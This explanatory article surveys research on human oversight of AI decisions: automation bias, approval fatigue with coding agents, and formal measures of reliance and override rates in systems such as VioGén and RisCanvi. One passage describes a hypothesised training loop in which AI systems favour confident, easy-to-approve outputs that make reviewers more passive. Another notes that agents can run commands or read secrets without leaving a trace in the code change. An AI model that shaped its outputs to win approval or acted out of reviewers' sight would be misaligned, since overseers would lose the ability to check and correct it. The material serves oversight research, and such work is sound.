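# How supervisors can tell when people have stopped deciding in joint human-AI decisions

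## Passive reviewers and AI-dominated decisions

Many organisations now let an AI system recommend or carry out decisions and keep a person to check it, a role usually called human oversight. A hospital may use software to read scans while a doctor makes the diagnosis, and an insurer may score claims with a model while a claims handler decides on payment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, in which someone monitors the system and intervenes when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law call for it.

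The reviewer is the person who decides with the AI's advice, or who approves what the AI proposes to do. The supervisor is the manager, auditor or regulator who has to find out whether the reviewer really takes part in the decision. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, software marks a suspected bleed on a head scan and attaches a probability to it. The doctor on duty looks at the image and decides on treatment, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. If the doctor stops looking at the images and signs whatever the software marked, the hospital still has a reviewer on the rota and a signature under every diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. A doctor who could intervene but no longer looks at the images creates the same illusion.

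### Three ways of deciding with an AI

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. For example, software ranks job applicants, and a recruiter reads some of the files and picks the people to interview. Formally, the choice is the recruiter's.

In another arrangement, an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of actions by itself, does the work and a person approves its steps. A coding agent asked to fix a fault, for example, reads files, edits them and runs commands, stopping at some points to ask the developer for permission. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed experienced developers, most of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, about how they oversee such agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it, watched it run and reviewed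 the result. Decisions were therefore spread over several stages, and a developer may judge well at one and badly at the next. The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Even a careful review of the finished code can miss some of what the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), another study of developers, points out that an agent may run a command or read a secret without leaving any trace in the code change.

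The third arrangement is conversation. Someone with savings to invest talks the options through with a chatbot and comes away with a view. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) studied this experimentally. Participants ranked three pharmaceutical shares, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked the shares again. The researchers chose shares for which several rankings were defensible, so nobody could call a participant's final answer wrong. Many real conversations with chatbots also lack a single right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that deference to the machine is harder to detect, and may matter more, in life choices and ethical judgements, which have no benchmark for a correct answer.

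### Not looking, and giving way

A passive reviewer approves the AI's output without examining the case. A joint decision is AI-dominated if it would have been the same whatever the reviewer's own judgement was. A decision can therefore be AI-dominated even when the reviewer examined the case.

Passive reviewers and AI-dominated decisions often occur together. The psychologists Shaw and Nave call this combination "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and lets it override their own judgement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like AI, distinguishes this from ordinary delegation, in which the machine's output supports the person's judgement without replacing it. For example, an accountant who has a spreadsheet add up the columns and then decides what the total means is delegating.

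But a reviewer can check the evidence and still defer to the machine. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed each fault and proposed a repair, and the students could open the system's readings to check it. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Some students accepted it without opening all the readings they needed. Others opened every one and still accepted it, although the readings contradicted the aid. The researchers then stopped the simulation and questioned everybody. Most of those who had opened every needed reading and still accepted the diagnosis could not correctly recall what they had looked at. One student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and he could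 give no clear reason. He is only one student, but he is a clear case of an active reviewer whose own evidence did not change his decision.

The participants in the share-ranking experiment were less passive. They formed a view, wrote it down and then discussed it. Their rankings moved further towards the AI's when it tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values. The participants who started furthest from the AI's ranking moved the most towards it, while judging its advice less correct. Good arguments also change minds, so a change of mind after a discussion is not in itself a sign of domination. But Rahman and colleagues kept the recommendation and the evidence the same with and without the tailoring, so better evidence cannot explain the extra movement.

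It is easy to overlook the reverse case, in which the reviewer is passive but her own opinion still settles the matter. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models tend to agree with their users and so reinforce their existing beliefs. A manager who has decided to drop a supplier might ask a chatbot whether that is sensible, get a yes and read no further. She has examined nothing, but the decision still follows her opinion, because the chatbot would probably have agreed with the opposite choice too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier research in which people scrutinised an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion.

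Something similar happens with agents. Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve single steps almost without exception, many of them apparently by reflex, and push back far more often when the agent presents a whole plan. A developer who argues over the plan and then clicks through the commands is passive about the commands. The decision about what to build is still the developer's. (The danger is a command that does damage the plan never mentioned.)

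A supervisor who gives reviewers fewer cases and more time may get those who have stopped reading to start again, but this will probably do little for those who read everything and then defer to the AI.

### Why it happens

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect the evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, uses a formal definition from earlier research, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of error: missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, and following the machine's instruction when it is wrong.

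Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed participants real products from Amazon, followed by an AI summary of the customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in varying order. Whichever came first anchored participants' opinions. The reviews could shift an opinion anchored by the summary, but the summary could not shift one anchored by the reviews. Tasks such as choosing a dog leash for a friend are very different from diagnosing a patient, but an organisation can control whether a reviewer sees the file or the AI's answer first.

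Attention also fades when errors are rare. People tire and cannot keep watching for hours for something that almost never happens, and the machine's reliability also makes them complacent. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots, describes operators of very reliable systems who come to underestimate the chance that the automation will fail. A better system can therefore make people worse at reviewing its output. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* makes this point about software that warns doctors of prescribing errors, where greater accuracy reduces errors overall but leaves doctors less able to notice the ones that remain. The life-support experiment supports part of this. Students trusted the aid more as it kept being right, and those who had seen it fail early on checked it more thoroughly from then on. However,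 a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to accept the wrong one.

Workload makes this worse. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. With AI agents, the approval requests themselves add to the workload. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they are approving.

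Any of these causes can make reviewers passive even if they are as capable as before. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people with access to AI advice, most of it wrong, almost stopped declining to answer, and gave up answers they knew or could have worked out. Putting money at stake partly restored their use of their own judgement. The paper concludes that the AI reduced people's willingness to think for themselves but not their ability to do so. That conclusion covers only short experiments, and the ability may also decline over years.

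### Bainbridge's argument, and its version for AI agents

The classic argument about lost ability comes from process plants and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. This leaves the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may now perform like an inexperienced one, and has to step in when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Knowledge also decays, because people retrieve best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting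 on it and seeing the result. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing, and someone who takes over in a hurry lacks that feel. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more serious problem is that the company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that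 it is doing the job properly. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited Bainbridge's argument three decades later and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. The decay of unused skill and the impossible task also apply to a claims handler with a file on the desk, since neither depends on time pressure. Much of her argument does depend on it and doesn't carry over, and she ended by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when nobody is rushing them.

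In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents and summarize it as "Oversight degrades the overseer." The user of an agent has to get their own work done while judging whether each step is correct and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, so users fall back on quick habits, such as approving an explanation because it reads well. Each time, they lose a little practice at looking for evidence and doubting what they see, so they are less prepared for the next review.

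Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that could not have occurred in the machines Bainbridge described. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. A tired reviewer approves quickly. If the developer counts that approval as success, training can favour whatever is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans, and these make the next reviewer even more passive. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, inferred from how developers train these systems and from research on flattering chatbots. They do not measure it in a working agent.

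Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is unfolding. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they argue that explanations require the attention that is fading and can themselves anchor people's judgement. The third is that well-aligned systems will make vigilance unnecessary. Their response is that systems trained on people's preferences inherit the weaknesses of the people who state them. The reply about adaptation is the least well supported, because the evidence that using AI wears down judgement is still new and partly self-reported.

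Adaptation may in any case mean relieving people of small decisions. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend machine checks for matters that need no judgement. Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default used an automated check instead of step-by-step approval for users on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Those users no longer review most steps, so whether they are still deciding depends on their part in planning the work and judging the finished result.

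### Why agreement proves little

Two claims handlers each accept every recommendation a model makes in a month when it makes no mistakes. One reads every file and forms a view before agreeing with the model, while the other just clicks "accept". Their records are identical. The handlers differ in what they would have done if the model had given different answers, but the records contain only the answers it gave. Researchers have developed formal measures based on what people would have done in such cases, but these need more data than an ordinary case file holds.

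The better the system, the fewer cases a supervisor can use to tell the two handlers apart. Even accepting an error does not prove that a handler has stopped deciding, because a careful reviewer sometimes makes the same mistake as the machine. Disagreement is no more reliable as a sign, because handlers who know that their manager wants to see rejections can supply them in cases where the outcome does not matter. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any such signal loses value once it becomes a target. Records of diligence can mislead in the same way. In the life-support experiment, the students who opened every reading but took in nothing left a log that looked exactly like careful checking.

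### Why supervisors cannot simply ask

Reviewers are poor judges of their own passivity, so asking them is unreliable, though it would be easier than any of these methods. Three of the students who had opened every reading told the researchers that a flow they had checked was normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when it was far lower. They had no evident reason to lie, and seem to have remembered the reading that the aid had led them to expect.

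People also misjudge how far an AI has moved them. Wang and colleagues found that participants consistently rated customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summary, even though the summary sometimes influenced their opinion more. In the experiment with the shares, people whose rankings had moved further towards the AI did not rate it as more correct or more trustworthy, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the effect. They did report feeling more influenced, which suggests that supervisors learn more by asking about influence than about quality. Supervisors can't rely on people's confidence either. Shaw and Nave found that consulting an AI made people surer of their answers even when it had led them to wrong ones.

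*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that what people said about their advisers mostly matched how far they relied on them. Where the two differed, people had often noticed signs of a bad adviser and reported them in their ratings, but kept relying on it as before. A reviewer may therefore truthfully tell a supervisor that the system makes mistakes and still approve its next mistake.

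## Formal measures of who made the decision

Two claims handlers who accept every recommendation leave the same record, even if only one of them reads the files. Experimenters address this by asking participants to decide alone, then showing them the AI's answer and asking for a final decision. The first answer is the closest thing to a record of the participant's own judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this order.

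### Comparing the three answers

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, which doesn't require knowing the reviewer's first answer. The override rate, the share of recommendations that the reviewer rejects or changes, is 100% minus the agreement fraction. The agreement fraction doesn't distinguish cases in which the reviewer gave way from those in which she would have made the same decision anyway. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes all cases of initial agreement from its measures of reliance.

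The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the reviewer adopted the AI's answer, counting only those where the reviewer's first answer differed from it. This can differ greatly from the share of all cases in which the final answer matches the AI's. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logical reasoning questions, with advice from an AI that was right two times in three. Participants' final answers matched the AI's in 66.5% of cases, but when they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only 45.3% of the time.

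Some decisions are amounts, such as the size of an insurance payment. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a handler puts the damage at €4,000, sees the AI's figure of €6,000 and settles on €5,500, she has moved three quarters of the way to the AI's figure, which gives a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice didn't change her estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the AI's figure. Averages can mislead, because a handler who always splits the difference averages 0.5, and so does one who copies the AI in half the cases and ignores it in the rest.

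Ibrahim and colleagues point out that switch fraction and weight of advice measure how far people rely on advice, but not whether they were right to. Judging that also requires knowing the correct answer. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that use it. Among cases where the reviewer's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which she switched to the AI's answer. Among cases where her first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her own. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both.

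Suppose a reviewer and an AI initially disagree on 200 yes/no cases. The AI is right in 120 of them and the reviewer in the other 80.

| | AI right | Reviewer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer switches to the AI's answer | 110 | 60 | 170 |
| Reviewer keeps her first answer | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Her switch fraction is 85% (170 of 200), her relative AI reliance is 92% (110 of 120), and her relative self-reliance is 25% (20 of 80). She gets 130 answers right, 110 by switching and 20 by keeping her own answer, compared with the 120 she would have got right by copying the AI every time.

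A supervisor's view of whether she is still deciding will depend on which of these figures they look at. She and the AI together got ten more cases right than the AI alone, but she gave up three out of every four of her correct answers when the AI contradicted her. If the 200 disagreements came from a batch of 1,000 cases, and she never abandoned an answer that the AI shared, her agreement fraction was 97%. A supervisor who had only that number would probably take her for a passive reviewer. She wasn't entirely passive, though, because switching in a random 85% of the disagreements would have produced about 114 right answers, and her choice of when to resist added about 16 more.

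Relative self-reliance is also hard to estimate for one person. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the AI gave only two wrong answers in each batch of six questions, so a participant's score for a batch depended on at most two cases, and on none if the participant had got both wrong unaided. As a result, scores varied widely between people. A more accurate AI would make the problem worse because it would give fewer wrong answers. When there are more than two possible answers, the reviewer and the AI can also give different wrong answers, and these cases count towards neither measure.

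### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be correct, because a reviewer can only judge how likely the AI is to be right when she decides. If an AI is right in 95 cases out of 100 and nothing in the files distinguishes the other five, the sensible policy is to follow it every time, yet by the usual definition she would have relied on it too much in five cases. The same definition produces a contradiction in published experiments. People working with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little, yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much.

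Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that the person goes with the AI when the AI's answer differs from the person's own. For yes/no cases this is the same as the switch fraction, which is 85% in the example. They compare it with the reliance level of a rational decision-maker who sees the file, the human answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever of the two answers has the better expected score. They treat this level as appropriate, so anyone above it relies on the AI too much and anyone below it too little.

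The framework also measures the loss from the mistake. In the example of 200 disagreements, each correct answer earns one point. A reviewer who doesn't look at the individual files can do no better than copy the AI every time, which earns 120 points. Guo and colleagues call this score the rational baseline. Now suppose that 140 of the files are routine, and the AI is right in 110 of them. In the other 60, a handwritten note contradicts the database, and the AI is right in only 10. A rational reviewer follows the AI on the routine files and keeps her own answer on the others, which earns 110 + 50 = 160 points at a reliance level of 70%. That score is the rational benchmark, and the 40 points between it and the baseline are the most that a human reviewer could add.

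The reviewer in the example scored 130, 30 points below the best possible score of 160, and Guo and colleagues split that shortfall in two. They first work out the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as she does, in 170 cases. That person would follow it on all 140 routine files and on 30 of the files with a note, and would score about 140, with 110 points from the routine files, 5 from the noted files where they followed the AI and 25 from the noted files where they didn't. The 20 points between 160 and 140 are the reviewer's reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often. The 10 points between 140 and 130 are her discrimination loss, which arises because some of the 30 cases in which she resisted the AI were the wrong ones. She lost half of the 40 available points by following the AI too often and a quarter by telling the cases apart badly, so she captured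 the remaining quarter.

The two losses call for different remedies. For reviewers who misjudge how often the AI is right, Guo and colleagues suggest showing its accuracy on past cases. A reviewer who knows its accuracy but relies on it in the wrong cases may need a better display, or a stronger reason to look at the file. When Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments, they found losses that the original interpretations had not accounted for. Measuring losses in points also avoids exaggerating harmless deviations. If the reviewer and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level earns the same score, so there is no reason to worry about the reviewer's.

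These measures require knowing what a rational reader could have inferred from each file. Researchers can estimate this in an experiment because they pick the cases, but in a claims office nobody has a list of the clues, so the benchmark would itself be a guess. The framework also implies, uncomfortably for anyone who wants people to stay in charge, that the appropriate reliance level is 100% if the AI is good enough and the reviewer has no information of her own. Every disagreement should then end in an AI-dominated decision.

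### Spotting the AI's errors

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to describe the reviewer's task of finding errors. The theory is a standard method in psychology for studying how people tell a faint signal from background noise, and here the signal is a wrong AI output. They separate sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given a certain amount of evidence for one. Response bias acts as a threshold, so two doctors may find a scan equally suspicious but only one overrules the software.

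Three reviewers each handle 1,000 yes/no cases in which the AI is wrong 50 times. Reviewer A overrides 20 outputs, all of them wrong, so 30 errors remain. Reviewer B overrides 20 outputs at random. On average, this corrects one error and turns 19 right answers into wrong ones, leaving about 68 errors. Reviewer C overrides nothing, so all 50 errors remain. A and B have the same override rate of 2%, but A removed two fifths of the errors, while B ended up with more errors than C.

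| Reviewer | Overrides | AI errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 20 | about 1 | about 19 | about 68 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Signal detection needs two proportions. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. A's catch rate is 40% and A's false-alarm rate is zero. For B both are 2%, because someone who overrides at random does so equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. Sensitivity, written d′, is the gap between the two rates after converting each into a position on the normal curve, and the threshold, c, comes from their average:

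d′ = Z(catch rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [Z(catch rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 2% to about −2. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, and a positive c means that she is reluctant to override. B has a d′ of exactly 0 and a c of about 2. Because A has no false alarms, A's d′ would be infinite without the usual correction, which adds half a case to each count and gives a d′ of about 3 and a c of about 1.8. A and B are therefore almost equally reluctant to override, but only A can tell right outputs from wrong ones. C's sensitivity is unknown, because a reviewer who never overrides may be unable to see errors, or may see them and let them pass.

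*When errors are rare, a high threshold for overriding is often correct.* Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2, which is good. If she overrides whenever an output looks more like a wrong answer than a right one, ignoring how rare wrong answers are, she catches 42 of the 50 errors but changes about 151 right answers to wrong ones. With a stricter threshold (a c of 1), she catches only 25 errors and spoils about 22 right answers, so 47 errors remain, barely fewer than C's 50. The best threshold also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Missing a bleed on a head scan is far worse than taking a needless second look, so a supervisor there should want a reviewer who raises many false alarms. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence of passivity unless the supervisor knows how often the AI errs and how serious each kind of mistake is.

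Accuracy can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice in four conditions from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Overriding it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Between the first condition and the last, the share of correct decisions rose from about 62% to 67%. People accepted good advice more often (77%, up from 68%) but rejected bad advice less often (36%, down from 44%), almost exactly as if they had agreed with the AI more whether or not it was right. By the formulas above, the pooled figures give a d′ of about 0.3 in the first condition and 0.4 in the last, while c rises from about 0.3 to 0.6, so most of the change was in the threshold. Because similar performance can hide different biases, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment in which 290 participants judged whether a theme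 was present, uses d′ and c as its main measures.

The same arithmetic works for taking advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, counting only cases in which the person first disagreed. For the reviewer with 200 disagreements, the hit rate is her relative AI reliance, 92%, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus her relative self-reliance, which gives 75%. Her d′ is about 0.7 and her c about −1, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad but a strong tendency to accept both.

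A low d′ can be caused by the interface as well as by the reviewer. According to Gaube and colleagues, a person can detect an error only if the relevant information is on the screen in time, she notices it, and she interprets it correctly. An interface that hides the AI's confidence or scatters the evidence over several systems lowers the sensitivity of even an attentive doctor. The workplace also affects thresholds. A productivity target that rewards quick acceptance, one of the obstacles to oversight that Gaube and colleagues mention, gives people a reason to let doubtful outputs pass.

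The method is straightforward for inaccurate outputs, because the scan either shows a bleed or does not. Langer and colleagues extend it to unfair outputs, where the supervisor must first choose a standard of fairness. Two supervisors with different standards would give the same recruiter different scores, even if both calculated them correctly.

### How much the AI's output leaves open

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the reviewer's contribution by how well someone who knew only the AI's output could predict the final decision. If the prediction is always right, the reviewer added nothing. The measure requires neither the reviewer's initial answer nor the correct answer. Douer and Meyer call the result causal responsibility, meaning the reviewer's unique share in determining what happens, and distinguish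 it from legal and moral blame. Their main example is a weapon that classifies targets and has a human operator who may authorise or abort the attack.

For a reviewer who makes the final choice, the formula is

responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

where X is the final decision and Y is the AI's output. H stands for entropy, the average unpredictability of something measured in bits. A decision that goes either way half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always comes out the same has an entropy of 0. H(X|Y) is the unpredictability that remains once the AI's output is known. A supervisor can calculate it from a two-by-two table of outputs and decisions, by taking the entropy of the four cells together and subtracting the entropy of the AI's outputs.

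Suppose an AI recommends paying 50 claims and refusing 50, and the handler follows it in 45 of each. She pays 50 and refuses 50, so the entropy of her decisions, H(X), is 1 bit. Anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision nine times out of ten, so about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. Dividing this by H(X) gives her a responsibility of about 47%. It would be 0% if she had followed every recommendation and 100% if her decisions had been unrelated to the recommendations.

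The 47% is easy to misread, since she overrode only 10% of the recommendations. The formula gives the higher figure because entropy rises steeply as soon as a decision stops being certain. The measure also does not reflect how good the decisions are. If reviewers A and B worked with an AI whose outputs were half yes and half no, and spread their overrides evenly, both would have a responsibility of about 14%, even though one is careful and the other random. A handler who tossed a coin for every claim would score 100%, and one who always did the opposite of the AI's recommendation would score 0, since her decisions would be perfectly predictable.

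A more serious problem for a supervisor who wants to know who decided is that the formula counts whatever the person and the machine both know as the machine's contribution. Suppose the AI and the reviewer are each right 95% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and face as many cases that call for a yes as for a no. The reviewer never sees the AI's output. The two will still agree in about 90% of cases, because both are usually right, and the reviewer's responsibility under the formula will be only 45%, although she made every decision herself. The formula measures what the reviewer adds beyond the AI, which is useful to someone designing the system but much less useful to someone trying to find out whether a particular reviewer has stopped thinking.

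Douer and Meyer use the model chiefly to predict how much a person *should* contribute. For a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and shares its designers' view of which errors are worse, responsibility falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and is close to 0 when it is more than triple. An operator who weighs false alarms and misses very differently from the designers has good reason to disregard even a much better machine. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, this difference raises the operator's responsibility from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

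They then tested the predictions in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), in which 60 students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors. The students judged whether rectangles were defective, which longer ones tended to be, and a red or green light showed a machine's verdict. Half of the students had a harder task (a sensitivity, or d′, of 1 rather than 2.3), and every student worked with both a weak machine and a strong one, whose sensitivities were also 1 and 2.3. Most groups came fairly close to the predicted responsibility. Students with the easier task and the weak machine, for example, had 85% against a prediction of 87%. But students with the hard task and the strong machine had 46% against a prediction of 12%, because they overrated their own ability to spot defects. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, below the machine's 2.3, so they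 would have done better to follow the light alone. A manager who demanded a minimum score for human responsibility would encourage the same mistake.

The students' ratings of how much they had contributed followed the measured values quite closely, so they did better than people in the experiments on advice and confidence described earlier. But the students learned after every rectangle whether they had been right, and few handlers or doctors get such regular feedback.

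### Why workplaces lack the first answer

| Measure | First answer needed? | Correct answer needed? | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction, override rate | No | No | |
| Switch fraction | Yes | No | |
| Weight of advice | Yes | No | Answers on a numerical scale |
| Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance | Yes | Yes | |
| Reliance loss, discrimination loss | Yes | Yes | The value of each outcome and what each file reveals |
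| Sensitivity and threshold for catching errors | No | Yes | Enough AI errors to count |
| Causal responsibility | No | No | Many cases under stable conditions |

Every measure in the table also needs the AI's output and the final decision, which most systems could log. (The next section covers override rates from real systems.) The reviewer's first answer is harder to get. The AI's output typically appears as soon as she opens the file, so she either forms no separate view or has nowhere to record it. Organisations buy these systems to save time, and asking people to decide once alone and once with the AI reduces the saving. Some have tried it, and the section on trials of review procedures covers the results. A supervisor cannot ask for the first answer afterwards, because by then the reviewer has seen the AI's answer. Memory is also a problem, since the engineering students in the life-support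 experiment could not correctly recall the readings they had opened.

People who use an AI agent may have no first answer of their own. A developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug has not written her own fix to compare with the agent's, and someone may ask a chatbot a question because he has no view yet.

Even when people record a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, that answer may not stay independent of the AI. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 participants diagnose fictitious patients with and without advice from an AI, and noticed that repeated work with the AI could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice on a new case. A reviewer who learns to think like the AI will disagree with it less and less in her first answers. Her switch fraction won't show this change, because it covers only the cases where she still disagrees.

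The correct answer is often unknown too. An insurer seldom learns whether a claim it refused was genuine, and a recruiter never sees rejected applicants at work. A supervisor can still tell reviewer A from reviewer B with fairly little work, by having a senior colleague re-examine the 20 cases that each reviewer overrode. The colleague will find that A was right in all 20 and B in about one. Finding the 30 errors that A missed takes much more work, because they are among the 980 cases A accepted.

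*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects tests of oversight under the European Union's AI Act to range from simple checklists to experiments on whether people actually catch errors, and warns that such experiments require substantial expertise in empirical methods and user studies. A hospital's compliance office is unlikely to have that expertise. Checklists are easier, but an auditor can confirm that a system has a trained reviewer and an override button without learning anything about the quantities in the table.

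*Beyond AI advice* shows how to estimate the rate of acceptance without asking reviewers for a first answer, provided that some people handle the same cases with no AI. The share of these unaided reviewers who disagree with the AI's recommendation on a case estimates how many advised reviewers would have disagreed without the advice. If 40% of the unaided reviewers disagree and only 10% of the advised ones do, the advice has removed three quarters of the disagreement, so the estimated rate of acceptance is 75%. The researchers calculated this for each case and averaged it separately for correct and incorrect advice, which gives the same two rates as the three-answer design. Because the estimate describes a group, it cannot identify an individual reviewer who has stopped reading the files.

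## Override rates and review times in deployed systems

Supervisors can calculate override rates and review times with little extra work if their case-handling system logs the AI's output, the reviewer's decision and the time of each. Researchers, auditors and journalists have published such figures for police forces, insurers and a child-welfare office. Most of these figures are consistent with more than one explanation of what the reviewers were doing.

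### Risk scores that staff rarely change

Spanish police use VioGén, software that estimates the risk that a man who has attacked a woman will attack her again. It calculates a risk level from a questionnaire that an officer fills in, and the woman's protection depends on that level, ranging from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers may raise the level by hand, and that a 2014 study found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure and concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm. Both figures may well come from the same study, in which case neither shows how officers behave now.

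An officer who considers every case and finds the level right 19 times out of 20 would also keep it in 95% of cases. The audit's finding about workload is more informative. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, officers raise the level in 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. A busy police station doesn't make a woman any safer, so unless busy periods happen to bring milder cases, some women would have received more protection from a less overworked officer.

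The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a case in which police accepted a "low risk" score. Lobna Hemid went home in 2022 without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The article also credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall. Even an accurate "low risk" category will include some women whose partners attack them again, so the killing alone doesn't show that the officer failed. Whether the officer failed depends on whether Hemid had told the police something the questionnaire missed, which an override rate can't show.

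Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Euronews (2024) reports that it scores prisoners on 43 risk factors and that its conclusions are included in the report a judge receives when a prisoner applies for parole. Prison professionals may disagree with the algorithm, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports only that their evaluations seem to match it in "the great majority of the cases", which could mean 80% or 99%.

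Eticas cites a Catalan study of 410 prisoners on temporary release in 2010. Of those whom RisCanvi had rated at high or medium risk of a violent offence, 42.7% did not reoffend. That figure does not show how many errors staff missed when they agreed with the algorithm, because a medium risk is not a prediction that someone will reoffend, and nobody in the prison could have known who would. A fair count would include only the errors that a reviewer could have spotted from the file.

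Override rates also leave out people who have no valid score. According to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025), 7,302 Catalan prisoners were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, and 5,785 of them had no valid assessment at the time. Staff had either not done one or let it expire after six months.

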